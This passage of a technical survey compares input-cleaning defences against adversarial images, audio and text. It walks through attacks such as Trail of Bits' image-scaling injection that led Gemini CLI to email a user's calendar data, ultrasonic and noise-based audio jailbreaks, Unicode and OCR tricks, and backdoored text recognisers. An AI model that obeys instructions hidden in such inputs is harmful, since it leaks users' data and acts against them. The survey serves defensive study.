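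*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how the security firm Trail of Bits used the technique for prompt injection in August 2025. In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, an image with hidden instructions. The model followed the instructions and used Zapier, a connected automation service, to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

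This depended on the tool showing no preview of the shrunken image and on the default Zapier configuration, which set the assistant to approve every tool call without asking. The firm also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the small one. The post shows that the attack can work on these products but gives no success rates.

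According to AllMind AI, a market-news digest, Google considers the problem a risk for users who have manually disabled safeguards, not a flaw in the default product. But Trail of Bits reports that the permissive setting came with Zapier's defaults, so a user could have it without turning anything off.

A later study, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025), gives weak evidence for its high success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zeeshan and Satti tested 20 images and report success rates of 87 to 91% in their results but 84.5% in their summary. They call the changes imperceptible without having asked any viewers, although their distance measure implies a typical change of about 18 to 22 brightness levels per pixel value.

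### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging defeats attacks that rely on a few decisive pixels, but a hidden message can also be spread over all the pixels in an image. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to work text into busy textures such as woven fabric and foliage. They counted an attack as successful when a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. They did not test whether people could read the text at full size.

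At 64 by 64 pixels, the attack's average success rate against four commercial models was 58.75%. It fell to 17.7% at 128 pixels, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336, so the attack depends on extreme shrinking. When the researchers placed the images on web pages, two AI agents noticed the hidden instructions far more often than those in comparison images. But they took a harmful action in only about 4% of cases, compared with roughly 2% for the comparison images.

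In a separate test on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area averaging. A median filter, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking made no real difference either. One likely reason area averaging failed is that it removes texture but keeps broad shapes. Letters that are 10 levels darker than their surroundings are hard to make out under random grain of about 40 levels. Averaging blocks of 64 pixels reduces the grain to about 5 levels but leaves the letters 10 levels darker, so they become easier to read.

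Zhao and colleagues had more success with a consistency check called ScaleGuard. It has a model read the full-size image and nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text keeps appearing only in the small ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images. When an attacker who had the detector adapted to it once, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images. It rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test, though its true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%. It also needs ten model readings per image. For the older kind of attack, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when the attacker replaces the entire small picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector.

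Averaging can also hide things from the model. A block that is half black and half at brightness 200 has the same average as a block of even grey at 100. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used such matches to build pairs of images that have opposite right answers to the same question but reach a vision-language model as identical data. Their method works for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined, and simple averaging does not prevent it. Telling the model to look again cannot help, because resizing has already removed the difference. In principle, someone could use such a pattern to show people something that an automated content filter cannot detect.

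### Choosing a remedy

Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all and limiting the dimensions of uploads instead. This prevents the attack by removing the step that causes it, but it also turns away ordinary users with large photographs. Xiao and colleagues judged the same rule infeasible for many internet services because people upload images of all sizes. Capping the reduction factor is a milder option. A two-pixel window covers every pixel in a twofold reduction, and the text that Zhao and colleagues hid rarely appeared when the image shrank only from 512 to 336 pixels. The cap has to apply to width and height separately, because the sheep image turned into a wolf when only its width changed.

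Quiring and colleagues recommend that operators who shrink images use area averaging when its equal weighting of pixels does not harm later analysis. Area averaging is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur detail, though any strong reduction makes small print harder to read. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that switching on anti-aliasing reduces performance by "only a couple percent".

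Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable algorithm because scaling attacks are not limited to the three common ones (nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic). Its post does not demonstrate an attack on area averaging, and Quiring and colleagues' tests against informed attackers are good evidence that area averaging exposes a hidden picture. But those tests concerned whole photographs hidden from human viewers. A prompt injection needs only a few legible words, and Zhao and colleagues show that words can survive averaging. Area averaging is worth using because it has little downside and blocks the easiest attack route, but an assistant with access to private data needs further protection.

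A preview lets the user see the image that the model receives. Trail of Bits recommends one for every transformation, including in command-line and programming tools. The preview has to show the processed file at its actual size, because Xiao and colleagues found that browser scaling can change what an attack image shows. It is also accurate only if nobody shrinks the image again, so an operator who sends images to an outside model should keep them below the size at which the provider starts resizing. Previews take up users' attention, and they don't help with unattended batches or users who cannot see them.

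Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence, particularly requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. In the calendar case, a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the email, regardless of how the text got into the image. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), the abstract of a talk on the same attacks, also suggests the action-selector pattern, in which a model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. Confirmation requests interrupt legitimate work, and people who see many of them may start approving them without reading. They also do not correct a wrong label or a false summary, since neither involves a tool call.

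## Cleaning audio: level, sampling rate, filters, compression and noise

Speech systems often adjust a recording's volume before processing it, but this doesn't remove anything an attacker has added. Stronger methods discard or replace part of the sound, which can damage the speech as well as the attack.

### Loudness normalisation

Loudness normalisation brings a recording to a standard level by multiplying every sample by the same number, the gain. This scales the speech and the perturbation equally, so the ratio between them doesn't change. For example, if the speech peaks at 0.1 and the perturbation at 0.001, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, they are 40 dB apart. A gain of 5 raises the peaks to 0.5 and 0.005, which are still 40 dB apart.

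Normalisation is useful because later steps depend on the audio's level. A recogniser may make more mistakes on speech much quieter than its training data, and several cleaning methods have settings in absolute units. For example, added noise that barely affects a loud voice can drown out a quiet one. An operator who normalises first can use one setting for everyone.

This works only if the gain reflects the speech. Peak normalisation sets the gain so that the loudest sample reaches 1. If a quiet speaker peaks at 0.05 and a knock on the microphone causes a click at 0.9, the gain is only 1.11 and the speech rises to 0.056. Without the click, the gain would have been 20. Setting the gain from the average level of the passages that contain speech avoids this problem, but the software then has to cap the click at 1. Automatic gain control, which changes the gain from moment to moment, amplifies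 the pauses and anything hidden in them.

### Resampling

The rule of two samples per repetition applies to sound as well as to shrinking images. A recording with 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz) can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, and one sampled at 8 kHz only up to 4 kHz. To convert from 16 kHz to 8 kHz, the software removes everything above 4 kHz and then keeps every second sample. If the recogniser needs 16 kHz input, the software interpolates the missing samples, but this does not restore the sounds above 4 kHz.

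Resampling without the filter causes aliasing. A 5 kHz tone sampled 8,000 times a second becomes a 3 kHz tone, so faint high-pitched sound can move into the range that carries most speech.

Removing sound above 4 kHz also removes part of ordinary speakers' consonants. Vowels lie mostly below that frequency, but much of the sound of "s" lies above it, which makes "s" and "f" hard to tell apart on an old telephone line. Context usually makes the word clear, but it doesn't help much with surnames or spelled-out letters.

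### Quantisation

Digital audio commonly stores each sample as a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. Quantisation rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a chosen step size, Q, usually 256, 512 or 1,024 in the experiments. This removes some changes and enlarges others, as it does with the brightness levels of an image. At Q = 256, a change from 1,000 to 1,100 disappears, while one from 1,100 to 1,200 grows from 100 to 256.

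The method works best in pauses, where it sets every sample smaller than half a step to 0. It silences quiet speech in the same way. At Q = 1,024, speech whose samples never exceed 500 is removed entirely, so the recording has to be normalised first. In louder speech, the rounding errors add a rough background noise.

### Low-pass and band-pass filters

A low-pass filter weakens everything above a chosen cutoff frequency. A band-pass filter also weakens everything below a second, lower cutoff. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) puts the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. Speech recognisers typically receive everything up to 8,000 Hz, so an attacker can use the frequencies outside the voice's range.

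Researchers trained Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, on newspaper sentences passed through different filters. With a band of 200 to 7,000 Hz, its word error rate fell from 5.90% to 5.55%, so a wide filter need not reduce accuracy if the operator can retrain. But a wide filter doesn't offer much protection. Attackers who knew about the filter put their perturbation inside the band and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with a band of 300 to 7,000 Hz. A band of 300 to 3,000 Hz cut that to 11 of 20, but raised the word error rate on ordinary speech to 6.40%.

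### Early successes and later failures

The first tests of these simple methods were encouraging. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, describe an experiment in which low-pass filtering undid 90.11% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method but noticeably reduced general accuracy. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe an experiment in which quantisation at Q = 256 restored the right word in 63.8% of attacks on a recogniser of one-word commands and reduced accuracy only a little.

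Five years later, in *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods against an attack that mixes fragments of speech sounds into a spoken command so that a recogniser transcribes a different one. They made 1,190 attacked clips from 20 recordings and sent them to four commercial speech services, and every attack worked when the clips were not cleaned.

- A low-pass filter at 4 kHz made almost no difference.
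- Resampling to 8 kHz lowered the attack success rate to 92.4% at Microsoft, 87.5% at Amazon, 71.4% at IBM and 63.3% at Google.
- Resampling to 4 kHz stopped about 60% of attacks at IBM and Amazon. Google's service does not accept recordings with so few samples.
- Quantisation affected only IBM's service, where the attack success rate fell to 73%, 61% and 47% as Q rose from 256 to 1,024.

Guo, Chen and colleagues point out that their quantisation result contradicts the earlier findings. It is also odd that their first two results differ, because resampling to 8 kHz and filtering at 4 kHz remove much the same sounds. The services may process low-rate files differently, in which case the missing frequencies do not fully explain the benefit of resampling.

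Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, came to a similar conclusion in a setting where the person cleaning the audio is trying to cheat. They added perturbations to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, so that speech recognisers would fail to solve them. The perturbations raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, from 6.6% to 111.9%. It fell to 108.9% with quantisation at Q = 256, 105.5% with a 4 kHz low-pass filter and 102.7% with resampling to 8 kHz. Replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours worked best, but the error rate was still 85.0%.

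The size of the perturbation explains part of the conflict. Hossen and Hei allowed changes of up to 350 units per sample, and rounding to multiples of 256 moves a sample by at most 128, so it cannot cancel the larger changes. The kind of sound also matters, because fragments of speech occupy the same frequencies as the command they alter, and a filter cannot separate the two.

The effect of cleaning also depends on which recogniser the attacker targeted. DeepSpeech, the recogniser the perturbations were made for, solved no puzzles even with quantisation at Q = 1,024. Jasper, another open-source recogniser, solved 16.4% with quantisation, up from 4.4% without it. An attack seems easier to disrupt when it was made for one model and carries over to another.

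### MP3, Opus and speech codecs

MP3 software cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and calculates the strength of each frequency in each. It then estimates which frequencies a listener would not hear because louder ones cover them, and rounds those most coarsely. The rounding removes small changes or enlarges them, as it does in JPEG. The operator's main setting is the bitrate. Uncompressed 16-bit speech at 16 kHz takes 256 kilobits per second (kbit/s), so MP3 at 8 kbit/s uses 1/32 as many bits.

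Speech codecs such as Speex model the human vocal tract, describing a sound as a simple source, like the buzz of the vocal cords, passed through a filter that represents the throat and mouth. Encoding alters perturbations that do not fit this model, along with anything else that is not a single voice, such as music or a second speaker. Opus, the successor to Speex, combines this approach with one closer to MP3.

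Rajaratnam and colleagues compared these codecs on 1,800 attacked and 1,800 ordinary recordings of single words, counting how often each transformation changed the recogniser's answer. The figures for ordinary recordings are calculated from the precision they report.

| Transformation | Attacked recordings whose answer changed | Ordinary recordings whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | About 1% |
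| MP3 | 70.7% | About 5% |
| AAC, a newer relative of MP3 | 81.2% | About 4% |
| Opus | 81.8% | About 5% |
| Shifting the stereo balance and lengthening by 1% | 82.4% | About 4% |
| Speex | 88.5% | About 6% |

These numbers overstate how well the codecs clean audio, because a changed answer is not always a correct one. Lengthening a recording by 1% and shifting its balance disrupted more attacks than MP3 did, even though it removes nothing, so much of the benefit may come from disturbing the alignment of a delicate attack. The codecs achieved little against Hossen and Hei's stronger perturbations. DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 99% after MP3 and 104 to 107% after the other codecs, and solved none of the puzzles.

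Heavy compression can also make recognition worse. At very low bitrates, MP3 and Opus halved the errors that an attack caused in OpenAI's Whisper recogniser but raised those of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, from 10% to about 17% (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*).

### Deleting what people cannot hear

The main part of Dompteur is a psychoacoustic filter, which deletes sounds that people cannot hear. Human hearing has three limits that an attacker can exploit:

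- Very quiet sounds are inaudible, and the threshold is higher for very low and very high frequencies.
- A loud tone masks quieter tones at nearby frequencies.
- A loud sound also masks quieter sounds that follow it within a few hundred milliseconds, and to a lesser degree those just before it.

The software splits the recording into short slices and measures the level S of each frequency k in each slice n. A model of hearing from the MPEG-1 audio standard supplies H, the level at which a listener would begin to notice that frequency. The filter then computes the output T:

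T(n,k) = 0 if S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ, and S(n,k) otherwise

At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only sounds below the model's estimate of the human hearing threshold. At Φ = 14 dB, it also deletes sounds up to 14 dB above that threshold, which people can hear.

Eisenhofer and colleagues did not expect to stop every attack. They wanted to force attackers to make changes that people would notice. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser and the filters, and no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker tried to turn each of 50 spoken sentences into "send secret financial report". An older attack that hides its changes in the inaudible parts of the sound failed completely, because the filter deletes exactly those parts. The informed attacker did better:

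| Setting | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average level of the speech relative to the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, perturbation hidden from listeners | 37 | 8.7 dB louder |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB louder |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | 4.7 dB quieter |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | 7.1 dB quieter |
| Φ = 12 | 2 | 15.6 dB quieter |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | No successful attacks |

The paper's main result is that the filter forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of perturbation on average. That figure compares the first row with the row for Φ = 12, so it is based on two successful clips. The result at Φ = 6 is smaller but much more reliable, since it comes from 46 clips, in which the perturbation had about three times the energy of the speech. In a listening test with 355 people, participants easily distinguished the attacked clips from ordinary ones.

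With the 200 to 7,000 Hz band-pass filter also in place, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14, about a third higher than unmodified Kaldi's 5.90%. The researchers had retrained the recogniser for each of these settings. When they gave filtered recordings to the unmodified version, its word error rate rose to 8.74%, which means it had been relying on sounds that people cannot hear. An operator who rents a recogniser and cannot retrain it would face this larger loss of accuracy. Making the attack audible also doesn't help a system that transcribes thousands of voicemails overnight, because nobody is listening to them.

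### Added noise

Random noise can disrupt an adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation has to push the model towards one particular error. Speech models usually cope with a little noise because their training recordings contain some. The simplest method adds an independent random number to every audio sample. The operator limits the size of these numbers, which need to be large enough to disrupt the attack but small enough not to mask quiet consonants.

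Rajaratnam and Kalita added noise to one-word recordings in steps of 50 units on the 16-bit scale until the recogniser's answer changed. Attacked recordings generally needed less noise, so a recording was flagged if its answer changed below a set noise level. This detected 93.1% of attacked recordings. The detection rate was 94.5% when the noise was limited to frequencies below 2,000 Hz, and 91.5%, with more false alarms, when it was between 6,000 and 8,000 Hz. They caution that their results do not show the method to be secure against more complex attacks.

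An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker has to allow for background noise. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues computed attacks that allowed for random noise, shifts in time and missing frequency bands. When a laptop played these attacks and a phone recorded them, they worked in all ten trials, while attacks computed without these allowances never worked. Adding similar noise on the server is unlikely to stop an attack that still works after being played and recorded in a real room.

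If a cleaning step adds new random noise each time, it also lets a user who wants a jailbreak resubmit the same recording until one version works. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, played 100 harmful requests to ten open models, which gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of them. They then submitted variants of each request with changes such as noise, echo, altered pitch or codec conversion, and counted a success if any variant worked. The rate rose to 22.3%. Some of that increase may reflect the larger number of attempts, but none of the changes was computed to deceive a model, and several are operations that defenders use for cleaning.

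### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a pair of networks trained to compress and restore sound. The encoder turns each short slice of audio into a list of numbers. The codec finds the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed collection of such lists, and subtracts it from the original list. It then matches the remainder to an entry in a second codebook, what is left after that to an entry in a third, and so on. The decoder adds up the chosen entries and turns the sum back into sound.

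Suppose the encoder produces a single number, 7.3, instead of a list. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the codec picks 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second contains 0, 1 and 2, it picks 2, which leaves 0.3. Stopping there gives 5 + 2 = 7. If an attacker shifts the value from 7.3 to 7.4, the codec picks the same two entries and the result is still 7. A third codebook with steps of 0.1 would reproduce the attacker's change exactly.

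The operator chooses how many codebooks to use, which also determines the bitrate. Using fewer removes more of the perturbation, but using too few garbles the speech. The decoder was trained on recordings of real sound, so it fills in plausible detail, and at low bitrates it may produce the wrong consonant.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification works for sound as it does for images, by adding random noise and then removing it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes two earlier speech systems. AudioPure handles single-word commands, and WavePurifier extends the method to longer utterances. Several variants differ in how much noise they add. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes one that estimates a separate noise level for each recording.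 Another adds no noise and runs the complete denoising process on the received recording. It gives better sound quality but takes longer and needs a large collection of attacked recordings for training.

A purifier designed to preserve words may remove other information in a recording. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* notes that detectors of synthetic voices depend on subtle traces left by the synthesis, which a purifier for speech recognition is not designed to keep. An operator who screens calls for faked voices should screen the original recording.

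The newest comparison is unfavourable to purification. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tested a diffusion purifier and CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser, in front of a version of Whisper fine-tuned for Portuguese. With the purifier, the word error rate was 29.4% on ordinary speech and 54.4% under attack. CleanUNet barely reduced accuracy on ordinary speech, but the word error rate under attack was still 62.5%. Denoisers learn to remove sounds like traffic and hum, which a perturbation computed against a recogniser may not resemble. *TransferBreaker* promotes a rival method, retraining the recogniser, which had a word error rate of 15.1% on ordinary speech. It tested the purifier with its designers' recommended settings, and other settings might have suited Portuguese better.

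### Tests in front of an audio-language model

Sadasivan and colleagues also tried three kinds of cleaning in front of Qwen2-Audio, an open audio-language model. These included EnCodec, a neural codec, and spectral gating, which estimates the background noise at each frequency and turns down any sound that does not rise above it. The attack was a four-second burst of noise that made the model output the wake phrase "Hey Qwen". They tested both the original file and a phone recording of it played aloud.

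| Cleaning step | Attack success rate, original file | Attack success rate, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate multiplied by 0.4, 0.6 or 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral gating at 25 to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral gating at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kbit/s | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kbit/s | 50% | 0% |

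EnCodec did best by a wide margin, and it failed only at the highest bitrate, where it preserves the most detail. Multiplying the sampling rate by 1.4 stopped the attack even though it removes no sound, probably because the model received the clip slowed down and lowered in pitch. That change would affect every ordinary speaker too.

These results are a weak basis for choosing a defence. They cover only one phrase, with ten sampled answers per setting, and the attacker had not prepared for any of the three methods. The tests measured only whether the attack worked, so they do not show how well Qwen2-Audio understood ordinary speech after EnCodec at 1.5 kbit/s. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about these defences could get past them.

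### Commands that the microphone creates

An attacker can play a spoken command at frequencies too high for people to hear, and a nearby device may still record it as speech. *MetaGuardian* (2025) gives the usual range as 16 to 40 kHz. The attack relies on a flaw in microphone hardware rather than on a perturbation computed against a model.

An ideal microphone produces an electrical signal proportional to the sound. Real ones add a small amount of the sound's square. Following the derivation in *SUAD* (2025), let v be the command and f the inaudible frequency that carries it. The microphone receives S and produces an output with two main parts:

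S = (v + 1) · cos(2πft)

output = A · S + B · S²

A and B are fixed properties of the microphone. The first part stays at the inaudible frequency. Squaring the cosine splits the second part in two: one half moves up to twice the frequency f, and the other half moves down into the range of speech. Once the device has filtered out the high frequencies, this remains:

(B/2) · (v² + 2v + 1)

The term 2v is the attacker's command, now at its normal pitch. The 1 is a constant that makes no sound, and v² is distortion.

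According to *MetaGuardian*, the mixing happens in the amplifier behind the microphone's sensor. A filter in front of the amplifier can reduce the problem, but modifying commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice. Filtering the finished recording is too late, because by then the command occupies the same frequencies as any other voice. A recording saved at 16 kHz has also lost everything above 8 kHz, including any trace of the original ultrasound. MP3, quantisation and denoising are no better suited, because they are meant to preserve speech and the recording now contains the command as speech.

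The early attacks needed special ultrasonic equipment and delivered short commands to voice assistants. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes later attacks that used ordinary loudspeakers at frequencies near the limit of hearing. Its own attack aims to deliver long jailbreak prompts to speech-driven language models, partly by correcting for the distortion in advance. This correction could also make the command harder to recognise as artificial, so a service that receives only audio files has to treat the command like any other spoken instruction and control what the model may do in response.

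### The audio methods compared

The settings are those of the experiments above. The computing costs are rough, since few of the papers measured them.

| Method | Main setting | What it removes | What it blurs or invents | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness normalisation | Target level; peak or average | Nothing | Leaves quiet speech quiet after a loud click if based on the peak | Negligible |
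| Resampling | New sampling rate (8 kHz) | Everything above half the new rate | Weakens "s" and similar sounds; creates false tones if the filter is missing | Negligible |
| Quantisation | Step Q (256 to 1,024) | Small changes that do not cross a rounding boundary; it enlarges the others | Silences quiet speech; adds rough noise | Negligible |
| Low-pass or band-pass filter | Cutoff frequencies (4 kHz; 200 to 7,000 Hz) | Perturbations outside the band | Dulls consonants if the band is narrow | Negligible |
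| MP3, Opus, Speex | Bitrate | Small changes that louder sounds mask, or that do not fit a voice | Distorts speech at low bitrates; speech codecs also distort music and overlapping voices | Low; needs no graphics processor |
| Psychoacoustic filter | Margin Φ (0 to 14 dB) | Inaudible sounds, and faint audible ones at higher Φ | Removes quiet detail; needs a retrained recogniser to limit the loss | Low, plus retraining |
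| Added noise | Noise level; frequency band | The precision of the perturbation, not the perturbation | Buries quiet consonants | Negligible |
| Neural codec | Number of codebooks or bitrate (1.5 to 24 kbit/s) | Detail finer than the last codebook | Fills in plausible sounds, sometimes wrong ones | One pass through two networks |
| Diffusion purification | Noise level | Perturbations well below the added noise | Rebuilds speech, sometimes with different words; may erase traces of voice synthesis | Many passes through a large network |

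## Re-rendering: passing on only the recognised text or speech

The methods described so far alter an image or recording and then pass it to the main model. Re-rendering passes on only the recognised words, or a new image or recording made from them, so the attacker's pixels or sound samples never reach the main model. An attacker can still control the words, either by making the recogniser misread them or by supplying hostile words that it reads correctly.

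### From image to text

Software that turns pictures of writing into text performs optical character recognition, or OCR. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, describe how Tesseract, a popular open-source recogniser, works. With the operator's own step added at the end, the pipeline is:

1. Layout analysis finds the areas that contain text and cuts them into images of single lines.
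2. The software scales each line to match the recogniser's training data.
3. A neural network moves along the line and gives, at each position, a probability for every character it knows.
4. A search picks the most probable sequence of characters.
5. The operator passes on the text and discards the image.

If the main model accepts only images, the operator can print the text in a standard font and send that picture instead.

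A colour scan of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels contains 4.2 million numbers, and an attacker can adjust each of them slightly. The page may hold only 2,000 characters. After re-rendering, the attacker can influence the main model only through those characters, which cannot carry a fine perturbation aimed at the model's image encoder.

The recogniser should only transcribe. If an operator uses a vision-language model to read the page, that model may follow an instruction printed there instead of copying it out, so the prompt injection succeeds at the recognition step.

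### From typed text to an image and back

Typed text can also hide things. Computers store each character as a number defined by Unicode, a standard with more than 140,000 characters, and different sequences of numbers can look identical on a screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen.
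- Look-alikes, or homoglyphs, are different characters with the same or nearly the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".
- Control characters make text appear in a different order from the one in which the computer stores it.
- Deletion characters remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

In one example, the reader sees a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, and a translation model produced a French sentence with account 4321.

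To remove such tricks, the operator's software draws the text as an image, reads the image with OCR and passes on only the result. Strings that produce the same picture then produce the same input for the main model. Long texts need care because the OCR software works on images of limited size. Shrinking a whole page to fit can make the letters too small to read, and cutting it into pieces can split a word or a letter.

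Boucher and colleagues tested drawing the text as an image and reading it back with Tesseract, a text-recognition program. They used a model that translates English into French and 500 attacked sentences for each of the four techniques. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. Tesseract misread look-alikes more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as the attacker added more of them.

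On ordinary text, the defence lowered the translation model's BLEU score by 6.2% (the paper does not state whether this means 6.2 points or 6.2% of the score). BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a person. The score fell because Tesseract occasionally misread harmless sentences. Photographed pages would probably cause more errors, since Tesseract had nearly ideal conditions in this test. The researchers drew the text themselves in a single font and had adapted Tesseract to that font. They also computed the attacks against the undefended translation model, so the test shows little about an attacker who prepares for OCR.

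Simpler rules can handle three of the four techniques without any misreadings. Software can delete the invisible characters on a standard list, although some languages need a few of them. It can apply Unicode's display rules to put the stored text into the order readers see, and it can carry out any deletions encoded in the text before the model receives it. An operator who receives only typed text should try these rules first.

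Look-alikes are harder to deal with. A table could replace each unusual character with its common counterpart, but Boucher and colleagues call this a daunting task because Unicode is so large, and the table would also have to cover characters that look odd but remain readable. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) replaced letters in common English words with similar shapes from more than 100 scripts and paid people to judge the results. About two thirds of the altered words with a clear verdict were legible, even without a sentence around them. The number of replaced letters and their distance from the originals predicted legibility poorly, so a rule such as "reject any word with three strange letters" would not separate readable words from unreadable ones.

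Leaving look-alike characters for the main model to interpret is also risky. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) shows a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but most popular language models fail to recognise.

### From speech to a transcript

For audio, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and the operator discards the recording and passes the transcript to the main language model. If that model expects audio, a speech synthesiser first reads the transcript aloud in a fixed voice. Both methods keep the attacker's waveform away from the main model, along with any jailbreak that depends on how a request sounds. Resynthesis doesn't restore anything missing from the transcript, and it may mispronounce names.

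### Attacks on the recogniser

Song and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can choose what a recogniser reads. They had full access to Tesseract 4.00 alpha, including its weights, and searched for an altered image x′ that solves:

minimise over x′: c · L(r(x′), t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

Here r is the recogniser, t′ is the text the attacker wants and L measures how far the recogniser is from producing it. The second term keeps x′ close to the original image x, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

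One test of the text-recognition program Tesseract used 120 pairs of words with similar spellings and opposite meanings, such as "superiority" and "inferiority", printed in 16 fonts. Tesseract read the unaltered words correctly at least 96% of the time in every font. After small changes to the images, it produced the opposite word in 79 to 97% of cases, depending on the font. The rate was above 90% for 13 of the fonts.

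The attack also worked on whole documents. In an email about troops in Afghanistan, Tesseract read "decrease" where the page said "increase". In another, it changed a date, turned 5 minutes into 50 and replaced the sender's name. Such errors carry over to systems that process the recognised text. A program that had correctly classified a set of film reviews as positive or negative got only 5% of them right after Tesseract had read altered images. For a second program and a set of longer reviews, changing 1 to 2% of the words was typically enough to reverse the classification with high confidence.

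However, these attacks did not work on an older version of Tesseract or on OCRopus, another recogniser. OCRopus first turns every pixel black or white, which destroys almost all of the perturbation. This conversion is a simple step to try for printed pages, but the attack was not designed to get past it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the conversion would stop an attacker who prepared for it. The researchers got one altered word to survive printing and scanning, but the change had to be about five times as large and was plainly visible. Tesseract rejects many images with that much noise.

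Song and Shmatikov knew of no defence guaranteed to work. Training a recogniser on attacked images is difficult because its output can be any string of characters. A program that checks whether the text makes sense would raise false alarms, and it could not detect a changed date or amount, because the altered text still makes sense.

Two years after *Bad Characters* recommended OCR as a general defence for typed text, *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) showed an attack that gets past it. The attack adds diritical marks, such as the tilde in "ñ", which Unicode can attach to any character. The marks appear in the drawn image and confuse the recogniser. The researchers found effective positions by trying many combinations and keeping the best, so they needed no access to the recogniser's weights. They used at most five marks per text and tested 500 texts for each system.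 TrOCR is a recogniser from Microsoft, and chrF scores a translation by comparing its short runs of characters with those in a human translation.

| System | Measure | No added marks | Up to five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Character corrections needed (lower is better) | 0 | 12 |
| TrOCR followed by a translation model | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| TrOCR followed by a detector of abusive comments | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
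| Translation model that works directly on drawn text | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |

Two marks were enough to lower the abuse detector's accuracy below 50%, the level expected from guessing. The marks were visible, but 93 to 98% of the 194 participants retyped the marked sentences correctly. For each of 12 sentences, including the six that had misled the detector, 80 to 99.5% of participants correctly judged whether it was abusive.

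Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting the attachable marks from typed text before drawing it. Their suggested filter covers 112 characters, including all those used in the attacks, but Unicode has 256 such marks by the paper's count, so an operator should extend the filter to the rest. The filter also misses accented letters that Unicode stores as single characters, such as "é", unless the software first splits them into a letter and a mark. Deleting marks changes the meaning of words in many languages. For those languages, Boucher and colleagues suggest training the recogniser on attacked text, but they warn that it may then start to read characters that people can't. Even the extended filter doesn't help with a photographed page, which has no character codes to delete.

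The recogniser can be compromised before the operator installs it. *Invisible Threats* (2023) examines recognisers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. When a certain pattern appears in the image, the recogniser adds invisible characters to its output, so the text still looks normal to anyone who checks it. Operators should therefore apply the rules for invisible characters to recognised text as well as typed text.

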